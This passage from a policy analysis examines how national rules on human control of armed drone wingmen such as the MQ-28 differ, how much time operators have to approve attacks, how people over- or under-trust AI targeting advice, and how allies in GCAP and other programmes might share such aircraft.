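Ruben Brekelmans, then Dutch defence minister, described the difficulty of agreeing limits as a "prisoner's dilemma", according to Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI*. Each government might prefer that everyone accept limits, but fears being the only one to keep them. If a British wingman had to stop attacking when jamming cut its link and a Russian one did not, Russia would gain from jamming both aircraft.

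The landmine treaty shows that fear of an adversary that isn't bound can drive states out of a binding agreement. Russia never joined the treaty. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the five members that felt most threatened (Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland) decided that they could no longer do without mines and withdrew. Their withdrawals were lawful because they followed the treaty's own procedure.

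Both sides tend to overlook Article 7 of the CCW, which deals with part of this problem. It keeps members bound towards each other even if a non-member is fighting in the same war. They are bound towards the non-member only if it also accepts and applies the rules. Britain could therefore join a new protocol and, unless the protocol provided otherwise, would not have to observe its limits on use against Russia if Russia had refused them. This greatly weakens the complaint about scrupulous states. It also weakens the treaty, because European air forces want wingmen most for a war with Russia.

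Voluntary commitments face the same dilemma. The Netherlands began a separate series of summits on responsible military AI in The Hague in 2023. The third took place in A Coruña in February 2026, and a fourth is due in Nairobi in April 2027 (Just Security, 2026). The United States and China both declined to sign the A Coruña declaration even though it was not binding, so fear of legal obligation cannot be their only reason for refusing.

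The argument about rivals also assumes that a country loses military advantage by accepting limits. The September text requires little that a careful air force would not do anyway, so a government that accepted it would give up hardly any advantage. It would give up more by accepting a duty to stop attacking when the link fails, or a limit on the number of engagements. Such rules would protect more people from a wingman's mistakes, but they would also be the hardest for a government to accept alone.

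## What counts as a human decision to fire

The text the UN experts adopted in September 2026 calls for "control and human judgment" but does not specify what a person must do to exercise them. The national standards are vague in similar ways. Applying each of them to the same attack, then changing the facts of that attack, makes their differences clearer.

In a hypothetical attack, an operator sits at a ground station several hundred kilometres from a wingman armed with air-to-air missiles. The wingman's radar detects an approaching aircraft, which its software classifies as an enemy bomber. The operator checks the evidence, agrees and authorises an attack on that aircraft. Software then picks the moment to launch. The MQ-28's missile shot followed roughly this pattern, though its operator was aboard a Wedgetail.

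### One attack and three variations

Each variation changes one fact and keeps the rest:

- Area order: the operator approves attacks on any hostile aircraft inside a marked area for the next ten minutes.
- Lost link: the operator approves the bomber, jamming then cuts the link, and the wingman fires at the bomber anyway.
- Substitute target: the bomber escapes, and the wingman attacks a different hostile aircraft without asking, although the link still works.

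The verdicts below are inferences from the published wording, not official rulings. Secret orders could be stricter.

| Standard | One identified target | Area order | Lost link | Substitute target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States: 2023 directive | Permitted | Needs senior approval or a waiver | Permitted, if the attack still fits the time and area the operator intended | Not covered by the approval |
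| Australia: system of control and 2026 AI policy | Permitted | No clear answer | No clear answer | No clear answer |
| Britain: 2022 policy | Permitted | Probably permitted, if the limits suit the context | Probably permitted | Probably forbidden, unless earlier limits allowed it |
| Japan: 2025 development guidelines | Design should pass | No clear answer | Design would probably pass; no rule on use | Design should fail if nobody can limit the choice; no rule on use |
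| Germany: 2022 government answer | Permitted | No clear answer | Probably permitted | No clear answer |
| France: 2021 ethics opinion (advisory) | Permitted | Permitted with conditions | Probably permitted | Forbidden without new approval |

Australia has the most blanks because its published documents describe a process for reaching decisions, not which orders would pass.

The area order here is looser than the earlier example, an order to attack one type of bomber. Software can try to recognise a type from a radar return or an image. "Hostile" is a conclusion about whose aircraft it is and what it is doing, so this order leaves the software to identify the target as well as choose it. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) suggests that a class as broad as "any hostile soldier" would not count as a specific target group under the American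 directive. The same reasoning should apply to "any hostile aircraft". French and British officials could accept the order more easily if it named a type.

If the link is lost, the operator has made the same decision as in the original attack but can no longer withdraw it. This is a familiar risk with missiles. Early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American drone that dives onto its target, could keep pursuing a selected target after losing contact, according to Just Security. The superseded edition of the Department of Defense directive expressly barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed aircraft from attacking, after losing their link, any target that an operator had not already selected. The bomber would have complied with this rule because an operator had already selected its target.

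None of the six standards appears to limit an approval to a set number of minutes. The American rule on time and area comes closest, but it depends on what the operator intended. The US Air Force's stricter promise would rule out a shot after the link had failed.

Attacking a substitute target is the clearest breach, but only if the operator's approval did not cover the second aircraft. Just Security describes a drone swarm sent against a particular formation of tanks that scatters before the swarm arrives. It is uncertain whether the swarm may then hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. The same problem could arise in an air battle if the operator approved an attack on a flight of four bombers and they split up. A wingman that had tracked one of them continuously would still be attacking an aircraft the operator chose. If it lost the track and found a similar bomber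 five minutes later, that bomber might not be one of the four.

Another wingman could not approve the substitute under the American directive, which, as Human Rights Watch noted, defines an operator as a person. It is less clear whether Germany would allow this, because the two-tier text's rule on substantial changes is a proposal to other states, not a German rule on firing.

### How much time the operator has

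Suppose the bomber is 60 km away and the distance is closing at 500 metres a second. The two aircraft would meet in 120 seconds. If three wingmen send requests to fire at once, the operator has 40 seconds for each decision. These illustrative numbers are generous. If the wingman had to fire before the distance fell to 30 km, the operator would have 60 seconds in all, or 20 for each decision. Delays on the link would reduce that further.

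An area order lets the operator decide without hurry, but it relies on older information. An airliner flying at 250 metres a second covers 150 km in ten minutes, so it could be far outside the marked area when the operator gives the order and in the middle of it before the order expires.

Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan (2025), in *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams*, tested people on a similar timescale. Participants watched a simulated radar screen in two-minute rounds. Clicking on an object showed details such as its speed, height, origin and response to an identification signal. Participants followed a decision tree to label it hostile or non-hostile. In preliminary trials each decision took 9 to 15 seconds on average, which allows 8 to 13 decisions in a round.

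On that evidence, 40 seconds is enough and 20 seconds may be. But the participants had no other duties and were given a ready-made rule. Even someone who followed that rule perfectly would have recognised only 87 percent of the hostile objects and mislabelled 4.6 percent of the others.

The researchers gave people 6, 9, 12 or 15 objects per round, and accuracy fell at the higher loads. A simple model came within 10 percentage points of the measured rates. It assumes that a person handles ten objects properly in two minutes and that the computer labels the rest at random, as it did in the experiment. Under this model, a person with 15 objects would end up with about 75 percent of the hostile ones labelled correctly and about 20 percent of the others labelled hostile.

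An air force would not toss a coin over the targets its operator had no time to examine. It would program the wingman either to hold fire or to attack. Using the same illustrative model with 15 aircraft, the choice has these effects:

| If the operator does not answer | Hostile aircraft attacked | Other aircraft attacked |
|---|---|---|
| The wingman holds fire (human in the loop) | 58% | 3% |
| The wingman attacks (human on the loop) | 91% | 36% |

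The second row assumes that the software proposes every aircraft on the screen, which a real system should not do. Better software would narrow the gap between the rows. Still, the operator works equally hard in both, and the wingman that needs the operator's approval to attack hits far fewer aircraft by mistake but lets many more bombers through.

The real figures could be worse than the experiment suggests. Kaza and colleagues excluded ten of the 28 participants because they completed less than 55 percent of their tasks. Some of the ten may have lost interest, but others were probably the ones who coped worst with the pressure.

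### Whether people catch the machine's mistakes

The radar experiment measured decisions people made themselves, whereas an operator of wingmen would more often judge a proposal from software, and could accept a bad one or reject a good one. Kahn and colleagues cite the American cruiser Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They say the ship's combat system had identified the airliner correctly, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 made the opposite mistake and accepted their system's incorrect output.

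*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. (Horowitz oversaw the 2023 directive at the Pentagon.) Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice that they were told came from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

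Across all the trials analysed, including those in which the AI was right, cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9 percent and the public in 9.0 percent. When the AI was wrong, the error rate was about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for the public, according to the paper's statistical model. Cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answer when told that the adviser, whether an AI or a person, had undergone extensive testing. That trust is sensible, provided that the claim about testing is true.

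The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials. This probably overstates their distrust, because the figure seems to include people who kept an answer that already matched the AI's advice. The number of trials it is based on is almost the same as the total number of easier rounds with AI advice.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports much heavier reliance on the machine. In the first experiment, 135 people took part in a simulated drone campaign. They saw eight pictures in quick succession, each marked as containing enemies or civilians, and had to remember how one had been marked. A robot that had warned them it could be wrong then agreed or disagreed with their answer at random.

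When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58.3 percent of cases. Their accuracy fell from 72.1 percent to 53.8 percent, barely better than chance. They were more likely to reverse if they were unsure of their first answer or thought the robot intelligent. They had unlimited time to decide, but the picture was shown again without its marking and they had no other evidence to check. Giving operators more time is therefore not enough if they cannot use it to learn anything new.

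The software's manner may also affect trust. In a second experiment, Holbrook and colleagues found modestly greater trust in the most humanlike robot than in the least humanlike. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* reports an experiment closer to the supervision of wingmen, in which 32 volunteers guided many simulated aircraft past enemy fire and could accept, reject or ignore an AI's suggested routes. They trusted a humanlike assistant more when it had a low rank. Although the volunteers were choosing routes rather than targets, an air force would be unwise to give its targeting software a reassuring voice.

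### How far the laboratory results carry over

None of these experiments put a trained air battle manager in charge of armed aircraft. The cadets were not yet officers, and Holbrook and colleagues state that their task was not meant to model real targeting. The percentages therefore don't measure how often an MQ-28 operator would approve a wrong target.

Professionals may be less likely to rely too much on automated advice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found over-reliance and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. Where experts did a task that resembled their own work, the evidence of over-reliance was much weaker or absent. An officer who knows that a wrong answer could kill an airliner's passengers has a strong reason to look carefully.

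There are also reasons to expect worse results in service. Laboratory software is often wrong, because researchers need mistakes to study. A wingman's software would have to be right nearly all the time before an air force accepted it. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more errors of this kind when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An operator who has seen 500 correct proposals may hardly look at the next one. The cadets' short survey could not reproduce that effect or test whether people notice a threat the software has missed.

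Field trials with several aircraft have so far given good evidence that the aircraft can work together with little help, but not of how well a commander would judge their targets. *GURU* (2026), a paper on software for supervising teams of aircraft, cites a programme by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which one mission commander supervised several cooperating aircraft, in some trials without communications or satellite navigation.

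### A hurried approval or a limit set beforehand

Campaigners who call a rushed approval a formality have a good case. If the operator sees only a symbol marked hostile and has five seconds to answer, the approval adds almost nothing to the software's classification. The robot experiment suggests that people without independent evidence will often defer to a machine that has no better information than they do.

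Requiring human approval is useful even when the approval is poor. A wingman that must wait for approval will hold fire if the operator is overwhelmed, has doubts or has lost contact. This protection exists because the default is not to fire, and it disappears if commanders teach operators to approve every request before time runs out.

Supporters of advance limits point to how armed forces already use weapons. An article in War on the Rocks argues that talk of a "loop" falsely implies constant human oversight, which even conventional weapons do not have. It says people exercise judgment when they authorise force, before anyone deploys the weapon. Someone planning a mission may have hours to study civilian flight plans, ask a lawyer, read the test results and choose an area that airliners avoid, none of which an operator can do in 40 seconds.

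This argument is convincing when the limits are tight. An order to attack one type of bomber in airspace closed to civilian traffic, with no more than two missiles and for no more than ten minutes, probably involves more human control than taking five seconds to approve an attack on a symbol. An order to attack "any hostile aircraft" does not, because the commander has left the hardest judgment, which aircraft are hostile, to the software and cannot correct it. Advance limits can also become a formality. A commander who renews the same area order every ten minutes through the night may stop checking whether it still makes sense.

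While the link works, an air force can use both kinds of control, setting tight limits before take-off and still requiring the operator to approve each target. If jamming cuts the link, only the limits remain. Semafor reported that drones in Ukraine are increasingly able to choose their own targets when Russian jamming prevents direct control. An air force planning for a similar war will therefore probably have to decide before its wingmen enter service whether the limits alone are enough.

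## Whether partners with different rules can share an aircraft

Two allies may disagree about whether limits set before take-off are enough and still want to use the same wingmen. No government appears to have let another country's operator authorise a shot from its wingman, so the evidence comes from older coalitions and from agreements on building and testing aircraft. This evidence suggests partners can share an airframe fairly easily but would find it much harder to share control of an armed one.

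### How the rules could collide

Britain has ordered the Wedgetail, the same radar aircraft that Australia flies. Suppose the operator of an Australian MQ-28 has to leave the area, and an operator in a British Wedgetail takes custodianship of it. The British operator wants the MQ-28 to attack any bomber of a given type inside a marked area for ten minutes. British policy probably permits that order, but Australia has not said publicly whether its own policy does. The operator must follow British orders, but the aircraft is Australian. If the MQ-28 shot down an airliner, Britain would have to explain the order, and Australia why it had lent the aircraft without conditions.

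Shared software can conflict with a partner's rules before anyone uses it. If Britain paid for an area-attack mode in a wingman that the United States also bought, the American version might need senior approval merely because it could select its own targets, even though the US Air Force has promised never to use it that way. Japan would face difficulty earlier, because its guidelines cover research and development. Its reviewers might stop Japanese engineers from helping to write a mode that Britain was free to use.

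Sharing data can also make one country's attack depend on another country's decision. In the MQ-28's missile shot, a Super Hornet identified the target and shared the track, but all three aircraft were Australian. If a French fighter supplied the track and a German wingman fired, the German operator might not know whether a French pilot or French software had marked the target as hostile. The French pilot might not know whether anyone would check the target before the wingman fired.

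Under international law, a state that knowingly helps another carry out an unlawful attack can share responsibility for it. But if a shot is lawful and breaks only France's policy, France would have a political problem rather than a legal one.

### Six remedies

The partners could design the aircraft to the strictest rule among them. If one country required a person to approve each target, every aircraft would wait for approval, and any partner's operator could take over without breaking anyone's rule. Countries that wanted a wingman to keep fighting under jamming would lose that ability. The partners might also struggle to find out which rule was strictest, since several governments have given no clear answer on area orders and any of them may have secret rules. Rules also change faster than fighters. Within seven years, Germany's parties narrowed their promise on autonomous weapons and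 then left it out of the relevant chapters of a coalition agreement.

Another solution is a common airframe with national software settings. The F-35 already works somewhat like this. Its users load files that help the aircraft recognise radars and other threats, and Australia and Britain prepare theirs at a shared laboratory in Florida. A Japanese wingman could have the area-attack mode locked while a British one had it available. However, a weak procedure for removing the lock would undermine it, and each version needs its own tests. The partners would also have to decide whose settings apply after a handover. Applying the owner's is safest, because a British operator could not then give an Australian wingman an order that Australia had locked out. The operator would need to know about the lock before combat.

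Coalitions usually manage such differences through national restrictions, known as caveats. Each government tells the coalition commander what its forces may not do, and a national officer, often called a red card holder, can refuse a target. This works well when planners choose targets hours ahead. Pilots can also apply national rules in the air. Australian Hornet pilots over Iraq in 2003 reportedly broke off several bombing runs under their own rules when what they saw did not match their briefing. An uncrewed wingman has nobody aboard to break off an attack, and a red card holder can't help much if the operator has 40 seconds to decide.

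The owner could instead keep the decision to fire and let a partner fly the aircraft. NATO's standard for controlling drones, STANAG 4586, distinguishes between receiving a drone's data, controlling its sensors and flying it. It has no separate level for authorising an attack, but partners could add one. In the earlier example, the British operator would direct the MQ-28 but would have to ask an Australian for permission to shoot. This would add a second radio link that an enemy could jam.

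All seven governments must review a new weapon for themselves under Article 36, but they can share test evidence instead of each repeating every flight. Sharing results would save money and might reveal a fault that one country had missed. However, if every reviewer relied on the same flawed test, they could all make the same mistake. Tests over the Australian desert may also show little about how the software would recognise aircraft above the North Sea, and companies may refuse to reveal the code that lawyers and engineers most need to understand.

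Common principles are the easiest remedy to agree on, but also the weakest. In 2021 NATO adopted six for AI: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Governability is the most relevant to wingmen because it includes the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. A wingman that kept attacking after losing its link would be hard to reconcile with this principle, unless a time limit on its mission was enough to satisfy it. The principles give allies a common vocabulary for test reports, but an air force could claim to follow them whether it required approval of each target or relied on an area order. Australia and Japan are not in NATO, so they have not adopted the principles as members.

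### How allies have fought under different treaties

All seven governments have joined the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines and the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions. The United States has joined neither, but it is still their ally and has fought beside several of them.

The mine treaty forbids its members to "assist, encourage or induce" anyone to do what it prohibits. A broad reading of this rule might have kept them out of many American operations. Australia and Britain therefore declared when they joined that taking part in operations with a country that used mines would not by itself break the treaty. Australia added that "assist" meant actual and direct physical participation.

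The text of the cluster munitions convention includes a similar solution. Article 21 lets members take part in operations with states that may use the weapons. A member still may not use them itself, or expressly request their use when the choice of munition is exclusively its own. It must also tell its allies about its obligations and try to discourage them from using cluster munitions. Campaigners criticised Article 21 as a loophole, and Canada interpreted it broadly in a 2014 law that lets a Canadian commander direct a combined operation in which an ally may use cluster munitions.

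This arrangement has kept alliances together, and a similar one would resolve some disputes over wingmen. A British officer could ask the United States for air support without specifying the aircraft, and would not be responsible for the American decision to send a wingman that selected its own targets. If the officer asked for such a wingman by name, Britain would find it harder to deny responsibility.

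The precedent is less helpful for a network, because Article 21 is written for cases where one party makes a request and another chooses the weapon. When software automatically passes a track to whichever aircraft has the best shot, there is no express request, and the country that supplied the track may learn of the attack only afterwards. On Australia's reading of the mine treaty, supplying data would probably not count as assistance. That reading would be convenient for the partners, but it would let a country contribute the most important part of an attack while disclaiming responsibility for the result.

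The treaties were also a harder test in one respect, because they impose legal duties, whereas most rules on human control are national policies that a minister can waive. If governments negotiate a protocol on autonomous weapons by 2028, they will have to decide whether it forbids assistance and whether it needs a provision like Article 21.

NATO's AWACS radar aircraft provide a closer precedent, because people from several countries serve in the same crew. Germany took its personnel off these aircraft in the Mediterranean in 2011 because it would not join the campaign in Libya. In 2008, Germany's Constitutional Court had ruled that the government should have asked the Bundestag before letting Germans fly on AWACS aircraft over Turkey during the 2003 Iraq war. The aircraft carried no weapons, but the court thought the crews could be drawn into armed conflict. A German who commanded an allied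 wingman from a console would be much more directly involved in the fighting. Partners who shared such consoles would need enough trained people to replace any whose government withdrew them.

### GCAP and the agreement on weapons

GCAP follows the second remedy, a common aircraft that each partner may modify. Britain could add an area-attack mode to its own aircraft and Japan could leave it out. Their rules would conflict only if a Japanese pilot took command of a British wingman, or vice versa.

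The companies that handle the weapons have adopted the same approach. FlightGlobal reported that MBDA's British and Italian branches and Mitsubishi Electric signed an agreement at the DSEI arms fair in 2023 on "aligning national approaches to effector integration". Mitsubishi Heavy Industries joined them in a broader agreement at Farnborough in July 2026. According to the UK Defence Journal, the four companies call themselves the Sovereign Effects Partners and will advise Edgewing on connecting weapons digitally to the fighter. They will not develop weapons together. The agreement replaces separate national contracts with a lasting international arrangement.

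MBDA's description of the work does not mention human control. "National approaches" seems to mean each country's choice of missiles and how to connect them, so the agreement does not appear to set a common rule on firing. It could still affect such rules, because engineers have to specify the messages that an aircraft must send before a missile will launch, and these could include an authorisation message. Each country could then decide who may send it, which would combine a common design with national rules. However, the missile could not distinguish a message sent by a person from one sent by a program unless the engineers added a further check.

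FlightGlobal reported that MBDA also presented weapons and remote systems at the 2023 Paris air show that would gather information together, share it and strike targets. If several missiles could divide targets among themselves after launch, the aircraft's lock would no longer control the final choice of target. A partner that required a person to select each target would have to examine the missile's software as well as the aircraft's. An agreement designed to protect each country's sensitive technology could make this difficult. If Italy bought a Japanese missile, for example, Italy's weapons review would need evidence from Japan of how the missile chose its targets.

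### A combat cloud with separate aircraft

France and Germany no longer plan a common fighter, but their promised standard for collaborative combat could still connect different fighters. Each country's operators would command its own wingmen. This would avoid the problem of custodianship unless the standard allowed one country to take over the other's aircraft.

The remaining problem is data, which the standard could address by requiring every track to carry a record of which sensor produced it, when, and whether a person or software had identified it. Germany could then bar its wingmen from attacking a target identified by French software until a German had checked the identification. The record would also help prevent the familiar error of counting the same evidence twice. If French software labelled an aircraft hostile using a German radar track, German software might treat that label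 as independent confirmation.

Such a record would let investigators find out who had made the identification, though a hurried operator could still mark a track as confirmed without looking at it. The July declaration does not promise one. Pistorius thinks joint arms projects with France are still possible but need a different set-up, according to Presse Augsburg's *Pistorius will Kampfjet-Entscheidung bis Ende März 2027*. Separate aircraft linked by a modest standard would be one such set-up.

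### Japanese observers at the MQ-28 trials

Australia has avoided the problem of shared custodianship by keeping sole custodianship of the MQ-28. On 18 April 2026 Richard Marles and his Japanese counterpart, Shinjiro Koizumi, completed an arrangement that lets Japanese air force personnel attend MQ-28 tests until March 2027. Army Recognition's *Australia approves Japanese participation in MQ-28A Ghost Bat drone testing* describes it as training. The visitors may attend briefings, watch flights and help analyse the results, but they have no authority over the aircraft. The arrangement does not create a joint command or commit Japan to buying the aircraft.

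The visitors may see mission planning tools, some of the combined sensor data and how operators work with the software. Australia hasn't published these details, which are among those outsiders most need to know about the MQ-28. But the visitors may not see the source code for the aircraft's autonomy or the full design of its mission system. Japan's technical reviewers would therefore learn how an operator gives an order, but perhaps not what prevents the aircraft from firing without one.

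Army Recognition also lists the four commands in the missile test as launch authorisation, patrol, target engagement and weapon release. If the list is right, the operator had to give separate permissions to engage and to fire, and so had a second chance to stop. The article gives no source for the list and also calls the MQ-28 a human-on-the-loop system, so the list needs confirmation from Boeing or the air force.

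Japan may soon have to decide how much of this evidence it needs. On 2 September, a Boeing executive confirmed that the company would offer the MQ-28 for SHIELD, a Japanese coastal defence programme that combines uncrewed systems with existing sensors and weapons (VOV, *Máy bay quân sự không người lái Ghost Bat*, citing Nikkei). Japan might use the aircraft for reconnaissance or to relay data, in which case a rule on firing would matter less. If Japan armed it, the trials would be an obvious source of evidence for its Article 36 review.

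The MQ-28 came closer to shared use in Valiant Shield 2026, an American exercise in which it operated alongside American and coalition aircraft, as Ryan (2026) reports in *Boeing MQ-28 Flies With U.S. Air Force In Indo-Pacific Exercise*. Before the flights, the US Air Force promised in a release, *MQ-28 Ghost Bat to Join Allied Forces in Exercise Valiant Shield 2026* (DVIDS, 2026), that a human would remain in the loop for all critical decisions, but it did not specify which country's operator would command the MQ-28. The exercise was therefore either a chance for an American operator to apply that promise to an aircraft developed under Australian rules, or a case in which the US Air Force relied on an Australian operator to keep it.

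### Letting buyers add their own software

According to Taylor (2026), in *Rheinmetall, Boeing Australia to team on collaborative combat aircraft for Germany*, the two companies proposed that Rheinmetall adapt the MQ-28 to German requirements and that engineers from both countries test software updates in Germany. Singsit (2026), in *Rheinmetall to establish German MQ-28 Ghost Bat integration hub for CCA*, describes an independent centre for this work. The centre would let Germany add its own sensors, munitions and mission software and keep the intellectual property, according to Yeniçağ's *Almanya'dan hava kuvvetlerinde dev adım*.

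The proposal combines national software with shared testing. German engineers could use it to install a lock that requires a person to approve each target, or a mode that Australia would not accept in its own aircraft. The companies have not said publicly whether "mission software" includes the functions that control weapons release or only those that plan routes and manage sensors. If buyers can change the release functions, two MQ-28s that look identical could follow different rules in the same formation.

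Australia would need to decide whether to attach conditions to the sale. The Arms Trade Treaty, which all seven governments have joined, requires exporters to consider whether a buyer might use weapons to violate the law of armed conflict, but not whether a person approves each shot. Australia could write a limit on software changes into the contract, but it would find it hard to demand a limit from Germany that it had not published for its own air force.

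Germany will not test the offer soon. In October it dropped its plan to buy the MQ-28 quickly, and a wider competition will probably continue into the next decade (Newdick, 2026, *Germany Drops Boeing MQ-28 Ghost Bat Rapid Procurement Plan*). The delay gives the defence ministry time to write a rule on weapons release before it compares the bidders.

### Germany's search for a fighter

Germany had not chosen a replacement for the joint fighter by early December 2026. It is considering joining GCAP or an Airbus-led project with other European partners, which Pistorius expects to produce an aircraft in the early 2040s. He has ruled out Germany leading a new fighter programme.

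Germany's approach to GCAP was serious. Andy Burnham offered Merz a part in the programme in October. At a press conference in Rome on 30 November, Merz called GCAP one of two alternatives and said he and the Italian prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, would ask their defence ministers to consult industry, according to Yeni Şafak's *Merz says Germany, Italy will discuss sixth-generation fighter jet program*. Merz had also raised the matter in Tokyo.

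How the current members would receive Germany is less certain. Mediafax's *Italia se opune planurilor Germaniei de a participa la dezvoltarea unui avion* relayed a Financial Times report in November that Guido Crosetto had firmly opposed an equal German role and proposed observer status. Canada had become the first observer in July (Dominguez, 2026, *Canada becomes first observer to British-Italian-Japanese GCAP fighter project*). An observer has no part in the design, and a German official called the idea unacceptable. Italy strongly denied the report and said it fully backed German membership (Kington, 2026, *Italy backs rapid German membership path into GCAP fighter program*). The two accounts may differ little, since Crosetto could favour observer status for now and membership eventually.

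GCAP has opponents in Germany. In an interview summarised in *Mit GCAP hätten wir eher einen Bomber* (2026), Michael Schöllhorn, the head of Airbus's defence business, objected that it would give Germany "more of a bomber". According to Sözcü's *Avrupa'da işler karıştı*, the works council at Airbus's Manching plant urged Berlin to reject GCAP and start a national fighter that other countries could join later. The council thought a prototype could fly by 2032. Schöllhorn and the council both have an interest in work for Airbus, but they could still be right about what the Luftwaffe needs. A defence ministry paper is also said to recommend Sweden and Spain as partners instead of Britain (Linnemann 2026, *Schweden oder Briten*).

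Germany's written rules would not keep it out of GCAP, because it rejects only weapons completely outside human control, and none of Britain, Italy and Japan has announced a wingman that works that way. The joint programme also does not include the wingmen, and Germany would be free to modify the fighter so that its own pilots had to approve every target. As a full member, it could also ask for a cockpit that gave pilots the evidence they needed to approve targets, whereas an observer would have to accept the others' design.

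Germany's parliament would be a bigger obstacle than the written rules, because German crews would normally need its mandate before joining allies in combat abroad. So a British commander could not assume that German operators would be available to take custodianship of wingmen on the first day of a crisis.

If Germany built a fighter with Sweden and Spain, all three partners would be sponsors of the 2022 two-tier text. In GCAP, Germany would work with Britain and Japan, which sponsored the rival draft articles. The first group might therefore find it easier to agree on a common rule, such as requiring a person to approve any substantial change to a wingman's mission. But no German official appears to have given human control as a reason for choosing either group.

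### A minor obstacle or an untested one

The record so far suggests that human control is a small problem compared with money and exports. Airbus and Dassault quarrelled over leadership and technology. Mediafax reports that Italian and Japanese officials fear a German entry into GCAP would delay the programme and take contracts from their companies, and AviationPros reports that Pistorius also worries about delay. Exports have divided partners even after they had built an aircraft together. Germany held up Eurofighter sales to Saudi Arabia until 2024 and to Turkey until 2025. Japan had to relax its export rules in 2024 to be able to sell the GCAP fighter abroad.

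The published rules on human control are also loose enough to avoid most conflicts. All the partners could accept a shot like the MQ-28's, in which an operator approved one target. They could buy the same airframe, share many tests and use different software settings without first agreeing on an area order.

This is good evidence that the rules will not stop partners from building an aircraft together, but weak evidence that they can use one together in combat. As far as the public record shows, nobody has tried having another country's operator authorise a wingman's attack. Japan's visitors could not command the MQ-28, GCAP has no armed wingman, and FCAS ended before it had one. Defence ministers may therefore have raised no objection only because the question has not come up.

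The Eurofighter partners had an agreement on exports for decades, but the political dispute became serious only when one government wanted to sell and another refused. A disagreement over who may authorise an attack could similarly go unnoticed until a commander asked to borrow an ally's wingmen, when there would be much less time to negotiate.

The partners could settle the matter more easily in an exercise. An Australian operator could hand an MQ-28 with a simulated missile to a British or American one, who would then give it an area order. Umpires could cut the link and check whether the permission expired, whose settings applied and whether both operators had expected the same result. Germany could also ask for a written rule on such handovers before it joined GCAP. But it wants full membership and a large share of the contracts, so it may not want to use its bargaining power on a rule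 for wingmen that the programme does not include.
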